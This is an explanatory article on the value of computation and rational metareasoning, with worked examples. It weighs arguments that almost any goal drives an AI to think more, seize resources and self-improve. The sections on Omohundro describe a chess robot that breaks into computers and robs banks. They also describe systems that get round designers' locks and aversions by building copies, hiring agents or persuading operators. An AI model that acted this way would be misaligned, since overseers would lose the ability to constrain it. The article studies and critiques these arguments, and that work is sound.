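# The value of computation: does every goal give an agent a reason to think more?

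## Deliberation as an action with costs and benefits

The value of computation is the improvement in a decision that an agent can expect from a step of thinking, minus the cost of the time, energy and machinery that step uses. An agent here is anything that selects actions in the light of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and from artificial intelligence, where researchers needed a rule for programs that could calculate almost indefinitely but had to act at some point. Thinking usually benefits an agent only by improving its choices, so the agent can judge whether thinking is worth doing as it would judge any other action. Rational metareasoning is the theory of which computations to run and when to stop and act.

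The subject has drawn wider interest because several writers on advanced AI argue that almost any goal, however modest, would give a capable machine a reason to think more, gather computing power and improve itself. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how much further thinking would help the machine achieve its goal, and how much time and other resources it would use.

### Choosing an action and choosing a computation

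A chess player has to choose a move, but she also has to choose which moves to think through, how deeply, and when to stop. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, call the choice of a move the object-level decision and the choice of what to work out the metalevel decision. *Learning to select computations* (2017) frames the distinction as two questions, "what should I do?" and "how should I decide what to do?" A computation is one step of thinking that the agent completes before it acts, such as simulating the result of an option, and deliberation is a series of these steps.

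Someone who tests a slot machine by playing it loses money if the machine is a bad one. A program that simulates a losing move loses only the electricity, and it would have used about as much simulating a winning move. Hay and colleagues use this difference to criticize a family of Go programs that picked their simulations by rules designed for slot machines. Such rules avoid options that currently look poor, which makes sense when every trial is a real bet but much less sense when the trial is simulated. They also include no condition for stopping, because their designers had an endless series of bets in mind, whereas an agent that deliberates has to stop at some point.

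In practice, deliberation can't always be separated from acting on the environment. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on software agents that operate a computer through its screen, points out that such an agent may have to act on its environment just to get an observation, and that one tool can both return information and carry out actions. The costs of deliberation then include the effects of those actions. But the paper keeps the basic framework, in which more computation is "not an objective in itself".

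### A worked example

Suppose an agent must take one of two options. Option A is worth 0.5 for certain. Option B is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it succeeds with some frequency that the agent does not know; every frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all those frequencies, B also comes out at 0.5. On present knowledge there is nothing to choose between them. (This is a special case of a model in Hay and colleagues.)

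Before choosing, the agent can simulate B once. The simulation succeeds with the same unknown frequency as B itself, so its result is evidence. A success is nine times as probable if the frequency is 0.9 as it is if the frequency is 0.1, and Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, accordingly shifts weight towards the high frequencies. The estimate of B rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A failure lowers it to 1/3. (In general, after s successes in n simulations the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2).)

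The agent can then take whichever option looks better. After a success that is B, at 2/3; after a failure it is A, at 1/2. Beforehand the two results are equally likely, so the agent can expect

1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12.

Without the simulation it could expect 1/2, or 6/12. The simulation is worth 1/12 before its cost.

That twelfth comes entirely from the agent's freedom to react to the result, so an agent that had already committed itself would gain nothing. An agent about to take A gains 1/6 by switching to B after a success, and one about to take B gains 1/6 by switching to A after a failure. Each result happens half the time, so the expected gain is 1/12 in either case. The simulation does not improve B or even raise the estimate of B on average, since half of 2/3 plus half of 1/3 is 1/2 again.

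The cost of computation, c, is what one computation takes from the agent in time, energy, money or forgone uses, measured in the units of its goal. The simulation is worth running if c is below 1/12, or about 0.083. Running it gives the agent a net gain of 0.033 if c is 0.05, but a net loss of 0.017 if c is 0.1, in which case the agent would do better to pick an option blindly.

The general formula for a single computation X is

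VOC(X) = E[max_i μ_i(s′)] − max_i μ_i(s) − c.

Here s is what the agent has worked out so far, and s′ is s with the result of X added. μ_i is the agent's estimate of option i, "max" gives the highest estimate, and E[…] averages over the possible results of X, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the first term is 7/12 and the second is 6/12.

This version values X as if no further computation could follow it. The full definition, which *Learning to select computations* credits to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, is the expected improvement from running X and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of the whole series. Stopping has a value of zero by definition, so when no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the option that looks best. Hay and colleagues write the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a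 sequence of choices under uncertainty. Each state is a record of results so far, each computation subtracts c, and stopping adds the estimated worth of the best option. The agent therefore aims to maximize the expected worth of the option it finally takes, minus c times the number of computations it ran.

Choosing computations also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that a good reasoner that metareasons perfectly will often do worse than one that does not metareason, because both reach the same answer and the perfect metareasoner uses more computation to get there. Some metareasoning can still be better than doing none or doing it perfectly.

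### When a computation is worth nothing

If the agent simulates A, it learns nothing, because it already knows what A is worth. Its choice therefore stays the same, and it ends up worse off by c.

A computation can also be informative and still have no benefit. If the worth of A rises to 0.7 and B stays the same, one simulation of B is as informative as before, and still moves the agent's estimate of B to 2/3 or 1/3. Both are below 0.7, so the agent takes A whatever the result, and the simulation, taken alone, has a value of minus c. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999), which summarizes a chapter of Russell and Wefald's *Do the Right Thing*, lists two cases in which an agent should not compute. One is this case, where the result can make no difference, and the other is when the time used outweighs the gain.

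A simulation that is worthless taken alone can still be worth running as part of a longer plan. Two successes in a row would lift B to 3/4, which beats 0.7. The chance of two successes is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the gain is then 0.05, so a plan to simulate twice, stopping if the first simulation fails, is worth 1/60 before costs. The plan uses 1.5 simulations on average, so it is worthwhile if c is below 1/90. A computation is certain to be worthless only if neither its result nor any further computation building on it could change what the agent does. If A were worth 1, the highest value B could have, every simulation of B would be worthless in this sense.

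### What thinking costs

Subtracting a fixed amount of utility for each computation is a simplification that suits urgent decisions poorly. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and an automated assistant must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Ventilating her needlessly could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of death from an illness such as pneumonia, while leaving respiratory failure untreated exposes her to cardiac arrest. The utilities of these outcomes determine a threshold probability of respiratory failure, above which the assistant should recommend ventilation.

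The assistant can refine that probability by computing for longer. But if she is in failure, the benefit of ventilating her shrinks as the minutes pass, until treating her is no better than not treating her. The threshold also shifts while the assistant computes. Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation to cover such cases. In its simple additive form, it is the expected rise in object-level utility (here, how well the recommendation serves the patient) minus the added inference-related cost (here, the harm done by the delay). This is the value of computation again, with a cost that depends on how much time passes and what is at stake.

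A rough method can therefore be the rational choice. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz argued that under time pressure, a shortcut with no guarantee of a good answer can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis. He was particularly concerned that exact calculation in the probability models that medicine requires can take longer than any doctor could wait. He also considered drawbacks other than delay, such as a physician's inability to follow the reasoning behind a recommendation. In an everyday example from an essay on Edge, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

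### Origins

The theory grew out of Ronald Howard's 1966 proposal that a decision-maker should value a piece of information by how much it improves the decision that follows. Howard had external information in mind. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* describes the later step as applying the same measure to information that an agent produces by thinking, which James Matheson did in 1968. The statistician I. J. Good reached the idea independently that year while considering how a chess program should direct its search. Good also coined the term "Type II rationality" for behaviour that takes the cost of reasoning into account, as opposed to Type I rationality, which ignores it. Horvitz and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1952 paper, while Hay and colleagues place the term after the chess paper. Interest revived in the 1980s, when Horvitz split the value of a computation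 into its benefit for the problem and its own cost. Between 1988 and 1991, Russell and Wefald set out the metalevel problem as a sequence of choices, with an explicit model of what each computation might return, and applied it to a program that played Othello, with encouraging results. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) starts from Howard's principle and, like Russell and Wefald, treats computations as actions among which a bounded agent selects.

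### What "a drive to think" can mean

The phrase can mean three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others. One is that an agent thinks longer about the decision in front of it, and the formula above applies directly to that case.

Thinking more can also mean acquiring more computing capacity, for example by buying processors, renting time in a data centre, or taking over somebody else's machines. This is an action in the world that uses resources and carries its own risks, and its benefits are spread over all the agent's future decisions. If the added capacity lowered c from 0.1 to 0.05, the simulation of B would become worth running.

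An agent can also redesign itself. Self-improvement is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own hardware, software or successor so that later thinking is better or uses fewer resources. This overlaps with buying capacity, since a new processor is also a change of hardware. But with redesign, the reasoner that makes later decisions may also differ from the one that approved the change, possibly in its goals.

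An agent can spend longer thinking about a decision without improving its ability to think, and vice versa. A chess program that uses every second on its clock thinks for as long as the rules allow without buying hardware or rewriting its own code. A surgeon may train for years so that she can decide in moments.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. A hiker who wants to see the view from a summit may want a map to get there, but will stop wanting it if a guide turns up. Thinking in the A-or-B example is also instrumental. It is valuable only because it can improve the choice, so if there is no longer a choice to make, the thinking is no longer worth a twelfth. Some people also enjoy thinking for its own sake, but that enjoyment is part of a final goal, and the value of computation as defined here excludes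 it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, writing about AI, used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. A drive in this sense doesn't require any feeling or urge, so a ball on a slope has a drive to roll.

So a drive is more than a reason. A calculation like the one above can show that a computation is worth running, and so that the agent has a reason to run it, but the agent may not notice that reason or act on it.

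Researchers disagree about whether every goal gives an agent a reason to think more, and whether a capable agent would act on that reason. Omohundro and others hold that almost any goal favours more thought and self-improvement, since better decisions help with nearly everything. They see this as a case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Work in the metareasoning tradition supports a more limited answer, that thinking is worth doing only while its benefit exceeds its cost. On another view, self-improvement would be useful, but a capable agent would still decline it because the improved version might not serve its goal. Some critics argue that, whatever more thinking would be worth, a goal alone does not produce a drive to do it without further assumptions about the agent.

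## The case that almost any goal favours more thought and self-improvement

### The chess robot

Omohundro (2008) opened *The Basic AI Drives* with a chess-playing robot, which hardly anyone would think dangerous. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gave the robot a definite goal, to win as many games as possible against good players. That goal doesn't include getting computers or money, but the robot picks its moves by running search algorithms, so more computing power would help it win, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Omohundro concludes that it will try to get both, if need be by breaking into computers and robbing banks, since its goal gives it no reason to avoid either. He thinks the same holds for most goals, because most take physical and computational resources to achieve.

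The robot could also get more out of the hardware it already has. The 2008 paper, republished in Polish as Omohundro (2024), gives as examples more efficient algorithms, more compact ways of storing information and better methods of learning. The robot only has to find and make such a change once, and then benefits in every later game. Over ten thousand games, even a small improvement can save many times the resources spent on it, though how soon it does so depends on its size and how often the robot uses it. An AI system might also run indefinitely. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) said that a system that learns faster or computes more efficiently performs better "forever". He expects such systems to work on themselves quickly, because they benefit for longer from an early improvement than from a late one.

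He also expects them to be careful. A bad change could stop the robot working or leave it with a different goal, and either would be a disaster by the standards of its current goal. So the prospect of redesign gives the robot a reason to study its own design, work out what its goal actually is, and examine the consequences of a change at length before making it.

People who worry about AI care about this argument because improvements might compound. In the standard account, which Salib (2026) summarizes and then disputes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, a first round of self-improvement produces a more capable system, which may be able to improve itself further, until the resulting agents are impossible to control.

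### Dividing resources between uses

An agent with limited resources has to decide how much to devote to thinking and how much to everything else. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", the last unit of a resource that each part of the system receives should add the same amount to expected utility, which is how well the agent expects to do by its goal. If one part would gain more from an extra unit than another would lose by giving it up, the agent does better to move the unit. Omohundro applies the principle to the computation each process gets, the storage each memory gets and even the effort that goes into each mathematical theorem. Earlier, in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) similarly held that self-improvement leads systems to allocate their physical and computational resources by a universal principle.

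Suppose the chess robot has 100 hours of processor time to divide between improving its search and studying openings. Spending x hours on search adds 4√x wins, and spending y hours on openings adds 3√y, so each extra hour on either adds less than the one before. If the robot divides its time equally, it can expect about 49.5 extra wins. At that point, another hour on search would add about 0.28 wins and one fewer hour on openings would lose about 0.21, so the robot should move some time to search. The best division is 64 hours on search and 36 on openings. An extra hour on either would then add about 0.25 wins, and the robot can expect 32 + 18 = 50 extra wins in total.

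In general, if U is expected utility and r₁, r₂ and so on are the amounts of a resource that go to each use, the agent should choose them so that

∂U/∂r₁ = ∂U/∂r₂ = …

for every use that gets anything. A use whose first hour would add less than 0.25 wins should get no time at all in the example. Redesigning itself is one of the things the robot could spend its hours on, so the principle can favour a great deal of self-improvement, a little, or none. It gives no special priority to thinking.

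Omohundro nevertheless expects a lot of self-improvement, partly because he regards any irrationality in a system as an opportunity for improvement. In his 2008 talk, he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles, using up time and energy without becoming better off by their own standards. Competition pushes people and animals to lose only those weaknesses of this kind that others already exploit. A system that could examine its own design would look for the others too, and would want to remove them all if doing so didn't take too many resources.

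### Bostrom's argument and his exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) reaches a similar conclusion, with more qualifications, in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions and so make it more likely to achieve its final goals. He therefore expects many types of intelligent agent to want cognitive enhancement as a means to their goals. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He points out that filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

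Bostrom makes a similar point about information. Howard proposed measuring its value by how much it improves a decision. By that measure, information never has negative value, leaving aside the resources needed to acquire it, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned. But Bostrom notes that this model includes idealizations that often fail in practice. In the model, knowledge is valuable only as a means, and other agents cannot see what the agent knows.

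His first exception is that an agent may not need to be as rational as Omohundro claims. A bookmaker could offer an agent with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by being inconsistent and saves the effort of making its beliefs consistent. An agent with reliable expert advice may also have little use for intelligence of its own. Knowledge takes time and effort to acquire and space to store, so an agent may prefer to have less of it.

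Some agents have reason to stay ignorant even if learning takes no time or resources. An agent may have a final goal of not knowing something, like a reader who wants the end of a novel to be a surprise. Ignorance can also help in dealing with others. A shop assistant who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't be forced to reveal it, and is safer if robbers know this.

Bostrom's most vivid case is the sea squirt. Its larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The larva has made its last difficult choice, and the tissue is now worth more as food. (Bostrom says that academics sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

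His general claim describes a tendency that depends on the agent's goal and circumstances. He makes a much stronger claim about an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, with a decisive advantage over everyone else. That agent could then shape the future to its own preferences, and would value cognitive enhancement very highly. The stronger claim doesn't apply to an agent with a small task and powerful rivals.

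### Thirty-two paperclips

Even a small task can give an agent a reason to keep thinking. Bostrom considers an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could test them, correct any mistake, and test them again. Each test adds less than the one before, but if testing has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent will keep testing and acquiring resources to test with.

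Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the agent is 99% sure that it has succeeded. Each test independently has a 90% chance of catching a fault, never raises a false alarm, and lets the agent fix whatever it finds. The first test adds 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to the expected outcome. If the agent finds no fault, its doubt falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so a second test would add about 0.0009. After another clean result, a third would add about 0.00009. The benefit never reaches zero, so an agent for which c is exactly zero would never have a reason to stop. If c were 0.0005, the agent would stop after two clean tests.

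Testing may have very little downside for an agent like this, because it cares only about having 32 paperclips and has no other use for the resources that testing takes. But its tests could bend a clip, and seizing computers could provoke people into destroying the clips or the agent itself. By the third test, a one in ten thousand chance of either would outweigh the benefit. The example shows that a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, but it depends on testing having no downside, or one that shrinks as fast as the benefit does.

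Bostrom gives a reason why acquiring more resources might keep getting easier. An advanced agent could launch one self-replicating space probe and let its copies gather resources across much of the observable universe. Even if the agent cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra matter to build computers that work out better ways to arrange that planet. Expansion could therefore remain worthwhile even with steeply diminishing returns. He adds that for agents without such technology, acquiring more resources may often not be worthwhile.

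### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) set out to give these arguments a mathematical basis in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their model divides the universe into regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions require resources, such as energy or a technology, which the agent can obtain through other actions. The agent assigns a utility to the final state of each region and carries out the strategy with the highest total utility among those its resources allow. It can leave resources unused, so having more never makes it worse off.

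The theorems are about whether the agent will leave a region alone if it doesn't care about the region's state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a set of actions in a region that together produce new resources and eventually replace any they used at the start. Their example is building solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to build them. If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy, at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.

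A third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δu be the greatest difference that the region's state could make to the agent's utility, u the best total it could reach elsewhere without outside resources, and U the total it could reach elsewhere with resources from the region. Every optimal strategy then extracts resources from the region if

U > u + Δu.

They illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a region containing 0, 0, 0 and is indifferent to one containing 1, 1, 0. Using only the first region, it could burn one bit to flip another and finish with a single 1. It does better by burning all three bits in the second region,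 which releases enough energy to turn every bit in the first into a 1. It would burn them even if another agent valued them.

The proofs are simple, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. Their main use is to show what the conclusion depends on. The agent takes the resources because, by assumption, they make a better outcome possible and the agent can recover whatever it gives up to get them.

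But the model doesn't show that an agent has reason to think more. Its agent always finds the best strategy without spending time or energy on the search, so further thinking could not improve its choices. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this gap and suggest that an extended model, with an agent of limited reasoning power, might reveal incentives to acquire computing power or become more rational. The existing model can represent extra computing power only crudely, for instance by letting an agent that normally acts once every hundred turns act more often after it obtains certain resources. They also find intelligence enhancement awkward to represent, because their agent is outside the environment it acts on. They have therefore proved a version of Omohundro's claim about resources, but his claim about self-improvement still rests on informal argument.

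### The argument step by step

Soares later restated that informal argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the dangers of AI, in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that whatever you want, "you can probably better achieve it if you make yourself smarter". They add that an AI would fix what it regards as flaws, which might include traits that people value. For example, an AI that began with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth.

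Omohundro, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument differently, but it can be set out in five premises:

1. The agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. Better computation would improve its choices.
3. It can change its own computation.
4. It knows that it can do this, and that its choices would improve.
5. The expected gain from the change exceeds the cost.

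If all five are true, and the agent has no better use for the same resources, it will make the change.

Omohundro defends premise 1, that the agent chooses by expected success, partly by definition. He counts a system as an AI only if it has goals and tries to achieve them by acting. He also argues that a partly irrational system will become more rational over time, because any parts that weigh consequences sensibly will try to extend their influence. This explains how a roughly rational agent might become more rational, but it doesn't apply to a system that never chose by weighing consequences. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build the premise into their model.

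The claim that better computation improves choices has the most support, and it applies to almost any goal. A chess player, a doctor and a thief can all benefit from more accurate predictions. Bostrom's exceptions are cases where the improvement may be zero, or where other agents' reactions may cancel it out.

Whether an agent can change its own computation is an engineering question. Omohundro mostly assumes it can, and argues that attempts to prevent this would fail. He says that if designers lock the hardware and hide the code, a capable system will look for ways around these barriers, and may persuade its operator to make the changes for it. Yudkowsky and Soares thought in 2025 that AIs could not yet remake themselves at will, because AIs understood the numbers inside them no better than people understand their own neurons. Both writers expect this to change, either because AIs will learn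 to edit those numbers or because they will design a successor that is easier to understand.

Premise 4 is that the agent knows all this. Omohundro says that any sophisticated AI will be able to predict the results of its actions, and Bostrom says that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize what would serve its goals. Both points are reasonable, but it is easier to foresee that improvement is possible than to foresee that a particular change will work. To evaluate a particular change, the agent has to judge how well a reasoner unlike itself would choose, and whether that reasoner would still have the same goal.

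The argument depends most on premise 5, that the gain exceeds what the agent gives up to get it, and its supporters defend this premise less fully than the claim that better computation helps. Omohundro argues that an agent makes the effort once and benefits from then on. That is a good reason to accept the premise for an agent that will face similar decisions for a long time, but a poor one for an agent with one decision left. Bostrom thinks the balance varies from case to case, and is confident of a very large gain only for the potential first superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the corresponding claim about resources a condition of their theorem. Yudkowsky and Soares say "probably", without estimating what an agent would give up to become smarter.

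"Almost any goal" is therefore plausible for premise 2 and much less so for premise 5. Better thinking would help an agent pursue a great many goals, but how much it would help depends on what the agent still has to decide, how well it already decides and what else it could do with the resources. Whatever its goal, an agent may reach a point where further thought is no longer worth the resources.

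### An agent built to dislike self-improvement

Designers could give the chess robot an aversion to changing its own code. Omohundro discussed this proposal in both the paper and the talk, where he imagined a system that felt nauseous at the thought of editing itself. He replied that the system would still benefit from improvement, so it would look for ways to get those benefits without triggering the aversion. It could build improved copies of itself, hand certain calculations to outside "assistants", or hire other agents to do what it wanted. It could also add a layer of software on top of its original code and reprogram only that layer.

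The reply works well against a narrow aversion. Suppose a better search routine would bring the robot 10 extra wins, but it counts any edit to its own code as equivalent to losing 50 wins. It won't edit the code. But if it can hire a programmer to build a separate program that does the same search, at a cost equivalent to 2 wins, it has a net gain equivalent to 8 wins.

Now suppose the aversion covers any increase in the computation serving the robot's goal, no matter where it happens or who causes it. By hiring the programmer, the robot would then lose the equivalent of 52 wins and gain only 10, so it declines. It also has no reason to look for a workaround, because any workaround would lead to the same increase in computation. Omohundro assumed an aversion to a particular act, but a designer could aim for an aversion to the outcome instead.

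Giving a robot an aversion to self-improvement would be hard. A robot that remembers a lost game and avoids the same mistake has, in a sense, improved its computation, and so has one that looks up an opening in a book. If the designers forbid all of this, the robot will play badly. If they allow some of it, they have to decide which improvements to permit, and a capable system might find a large one among them. Omohundro told his audience that keeping such systems from self-improving was "really a hopeless task", but his paper allows for an exception if the designers formulate the constraint very carefully. The paper's more cautious claim is easier to defend. Even an imperfect aversion would make some changes no longer worth making, because the robot would need extra resources to work around it.

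The detours also differ in whether they involve self-improvement. Building an improved copy counts here as self-improvement, because the copy is the robot's successor. Hiring an outside programmer gets more thinking done for the robot without improving its own abilities. If good help is always for hire, the robot is like Bostrom's agent with reliable advisers, which may have little need to become more intelligent itself.

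## The case that thinking is worth doing only while its benefit exceeds its cost

The argument for self-improvement depends most on its fifth premise, that the gain exceeds the cost. Metareasoning researchers check that premise one decision at a time. What an agent can gain from thinking about a decision depends on what it could still find out and how much difference that would make, and for most decisions both are limited. At some point, then, a rational agent stops thinking and acts. For simple decisions, one can calculate that point and how far it moves when the cost of computation falls.

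### Thinking as a series of choices

After each computation the agent has the same choice again: it can act on its current estimates or compute some more. In the decision process that Hay and colleagues define, let V(s) be what the agent can expect from state s onwards, where s is the record of results so far, if it makes all these choices in the best way. Then

V(s) = max{ max_i μ_i(s), max_X E[V(s′)] − c }.

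The first item in the braces is what the agent gets by stopping. The second is what it can expect if it runs the most useful computation X and then continues optimally. V appears on both sides because the value of one more computation depends on what the agent would do after it. This is a Bellman equation, which mathematicians solve backwards, starting from states in which the agent would certainly stop.

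In the A-or-B example, A is worth 0.5 for certain and B succeeds with an unknown frequency, every frequency being equally likely. Suppose c is 0.01 and the first simulation of B succeeds. The agent's estimate of B is now 2/3, so it can stop and expect 0.667. If it simulates again, it has a 2/3 chance of another success, which raises the estimate to 3/4, and a 1/3 chance of a failure, which brings B back level with A at 0.5. But a tie is worth more than 0.5 to an agent that can carry on simulating. Working backwards gives 0.540. Continuing is therefore worth

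2/3 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.540 − 0.01 = 0.670,

which is slightly better than stopping.

Repeating this calculation for every state gives the full rule. The agent simulates B twice and stops if the results agree, which happens two times in three. If they differ, it runs two more simulations. It then stops if the four results are split three to one, but runs a fifth and final simulation if they are split two to two. On average it runs 2.8 simulations. Its expected value after costs is 0.577, compared with 0.573 if it stopped after one simulation and 0.5 if it never simulated.

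### An upper limit

Solving the equation takes work, but Hay and colleagues show that a limit on the amount of thinking follows without solving it. Let N be the number of computations that the agent runs under the best rule. The agent doesn't know N beforehand, because N depends on the results. Starting from state s and finishing in state S_N, it can expect

E[max_i μ_i(S_N)] − c E[N].

It could also have stopped at once and taken max_i μ_i(s). The best rule does at least as well as that, so

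c E[N] ≤ E[max_i μ_i(S_N)] − max_i μ_i(s).

In words, the agent doesn't expect to pay more for its thinking than it expects the thinking to improve its choice. And no series of computations can improve the choice by more than the value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent would expect to do if it learned everything relevant at no cost. Dividing by c gives

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c.

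An agent that learned B's exact frequency would take B whenever the frequency was above 1/2. That happens half the time, and B is then worth 3/4 on average. The rest of the time it would take A. It could therefore expect 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8, which is 1/8 more than it can expect now. So if c is 0.01, the agent expects to run at most 12.5 simulations, and if c is 0.0001, at most 1,250. (Hay and colleagues state their bound with a more generous kind of perfect information, which in this example would include knowing whether B will succeed on the day. That would be worth 1/4 and would double both figures. But simulations of B can reveal only its frequency, and the same derivation then works with 1/8.)

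This bound applies to the average, so some runs could still be very long. In A-or-B, there is also a fixed limit on the length of any run. One more simulation helps most when A and B are level. In that case, if the agent has already run n simulations, a success would raise the estimate of B by 1/(2(n + 3)), and the chance of a success is 1/2. The simulation therefore adds at most 1/(4(n + 3)), which is 1/12 when n = 0 and shrinks as n grows.

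Once 1/(4(n + 3)) has fallen to c, no single simulation is worth running, then or later. A longer series isn't worth running either. The agent stops after the last simulation in any series, so that simulation would have to be worth running on its own, and it isn't. If the agent drops it, the simulation before it becomes the last, and the same reasoning rules out each one back to the first. Hay and colleagues conclude that the agent runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if c is 0.01 and 2,497 if c is 0.0001.

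Both limits are loose. At c = 0.01 they allow an average of 12.5 simulations and a maximum of 22, while the best rule uses an average of 2.8 and a maximum of five. The amount of thinking worth doing also grows much more slowly than these limits as c falls. If the agent had to fix the number of simulations in advance, an odd number n would improve its choice by 1/8 × (n + 1)/(n + 2), so a single simulation already provides two thirds of the value of perfect information. Adding one more to an odd number gains nothing, because it can at most make the options look equally good. The best fixed number is one if c is 0.01 and 33 if c is 0.0001, and each further hundredfold fall in c multiplies it by only about ten.

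Raising the stakes has the same effect as lowering the cost of computation, because the agent's decision to continue depends only on the ratio between the two. If both options were worth a hundred times as much, perfect information would be worth 12.5 instead of 1/8, and an agent with c at 0.01 would make the same choices about when to stop as it does in the original problem with c at 0.0001.

### Why looking one step ahead isn't enough

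Working out the best rule for when to stop thinking can itself take a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) valued each step of a search as if it were the last. They called this the single-step assumption, and an agent that uses it to decide when to stop follows the myopic rule.

An agent that follows the myopic rule can stop computing too early, but it never computes when the best rule would have it stop. This is because a computation that would be worth running as the agent's last is still worth running when the agent is free to continue afterwards.

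In A-or-B, an agent that goes by myopic value stops after a single simulation, however small c is. Suppose that simulation was a success, so that B stands at 2/3. A second success would only confirm B as the better choice. A failure would bring B level with A, and switching would then gain the agent nothing. Taken alone, the second simulation can't improve the choice, so its myopic value is minus c.

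It then gets 1/12 before costs, out of a possible 1/8. When the cost of computation is c = 0.01, the agent gets only about 0.003 less than it would with the best rule. At c = 0.0001, its net gain is 0.083, while an agent that simulated B 33 times regardless of the results would have a net gain of 0.118. An agent therefore loses more by looking only one step ahead as the cost of computation falls.

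*Learning to select computations* shows that the myopic rule is the best rule when every computation improves the decision by less than the one before. That condition fails in A-or-B, where the first simulation improves the decision by 1/12, the second by nothing and the third by 1/60. The paper gives the example of an emergency manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Leaving people in a city that is then hit would be a disaster, so one reassuring simulation may not make her confident enough to call off an evacuation, although two or more might. If she followed the myopic rule, she would never run the first one.

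An agent deciding whether to think more should compare stopping now with stopping at the best later point. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives this rule for agents that can refine a decision over several rounds of internal computation before acting, up to a fixed maximum. Suppose the first round doesn't improve the result, the second improves it by 0.1, and each costs 0.02. The first round alone is worth −0.02, but the two together are worth 0.06. Horvitz and colleagues had used a similar test for their medical assistant, which should make its recommendation only when no length of further computation has a positive expected value.

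Hay and colleagues propose a better shortcut, a "blinkered" rule under which the agent considers any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time. It did better than several other rules on 1,000 random problems with 25 options each, when the cost of computation was counted against the quality of the choice. The myopic rule's results stopped improving as the cost of computation fell, because the agent soon reached a state in which no single simulation could change its choice. *Learning to select computations* describes another shortcut. The benefit of a computation lies between its myopic value and the value of perfect information, so the paper's program learns from experience how to weight the two. On problems of this kind, it achieved 99.1% of the best possible score.

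### When the best rule overspends

Hay and colleagues show that even a perfectly rational agent will sometimes put more computation into a decision than the decision is worth.

In a variant of the example, B's frequency is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability. A success is twice as likely under the higher frequency, so each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the number of successes minus the number of failures, and after five of each they are even again. Perfect information is worth 1/12, because the agent would choose B when its frequency is 2/3, which is half the time, and otherwise choose A, whose frequency is 1/2.

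The agent's problem is to choose how big a lead to wait for. If c is 0.005, the possibilities are as follows.

| Lead at which the agent stops | Average number of simulations | Expected improvement before costs | Expected improvement after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.065 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 0.074 | 0.021 |

The agent does best to stop at a lead of two, though under the myopic rule it would stop at one. If c fell below about 0.0044, it would do better to wait for a lead of three.

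The average of 3.6 comes from taking the simulations in pairs. The two results in a pair agree with probability 5/9, in which case the agent stops. Otherwise it is back at a tie. Hay and colleagues give the chance of returning to a tie as 1/3, but that figure comes from the earlier version of the example, in which every frequency was equally likely. Here, the chance of one success and one failure is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, whichever frequency B has. The correction makes long runs more common than they thought but doesn't affect their argument.

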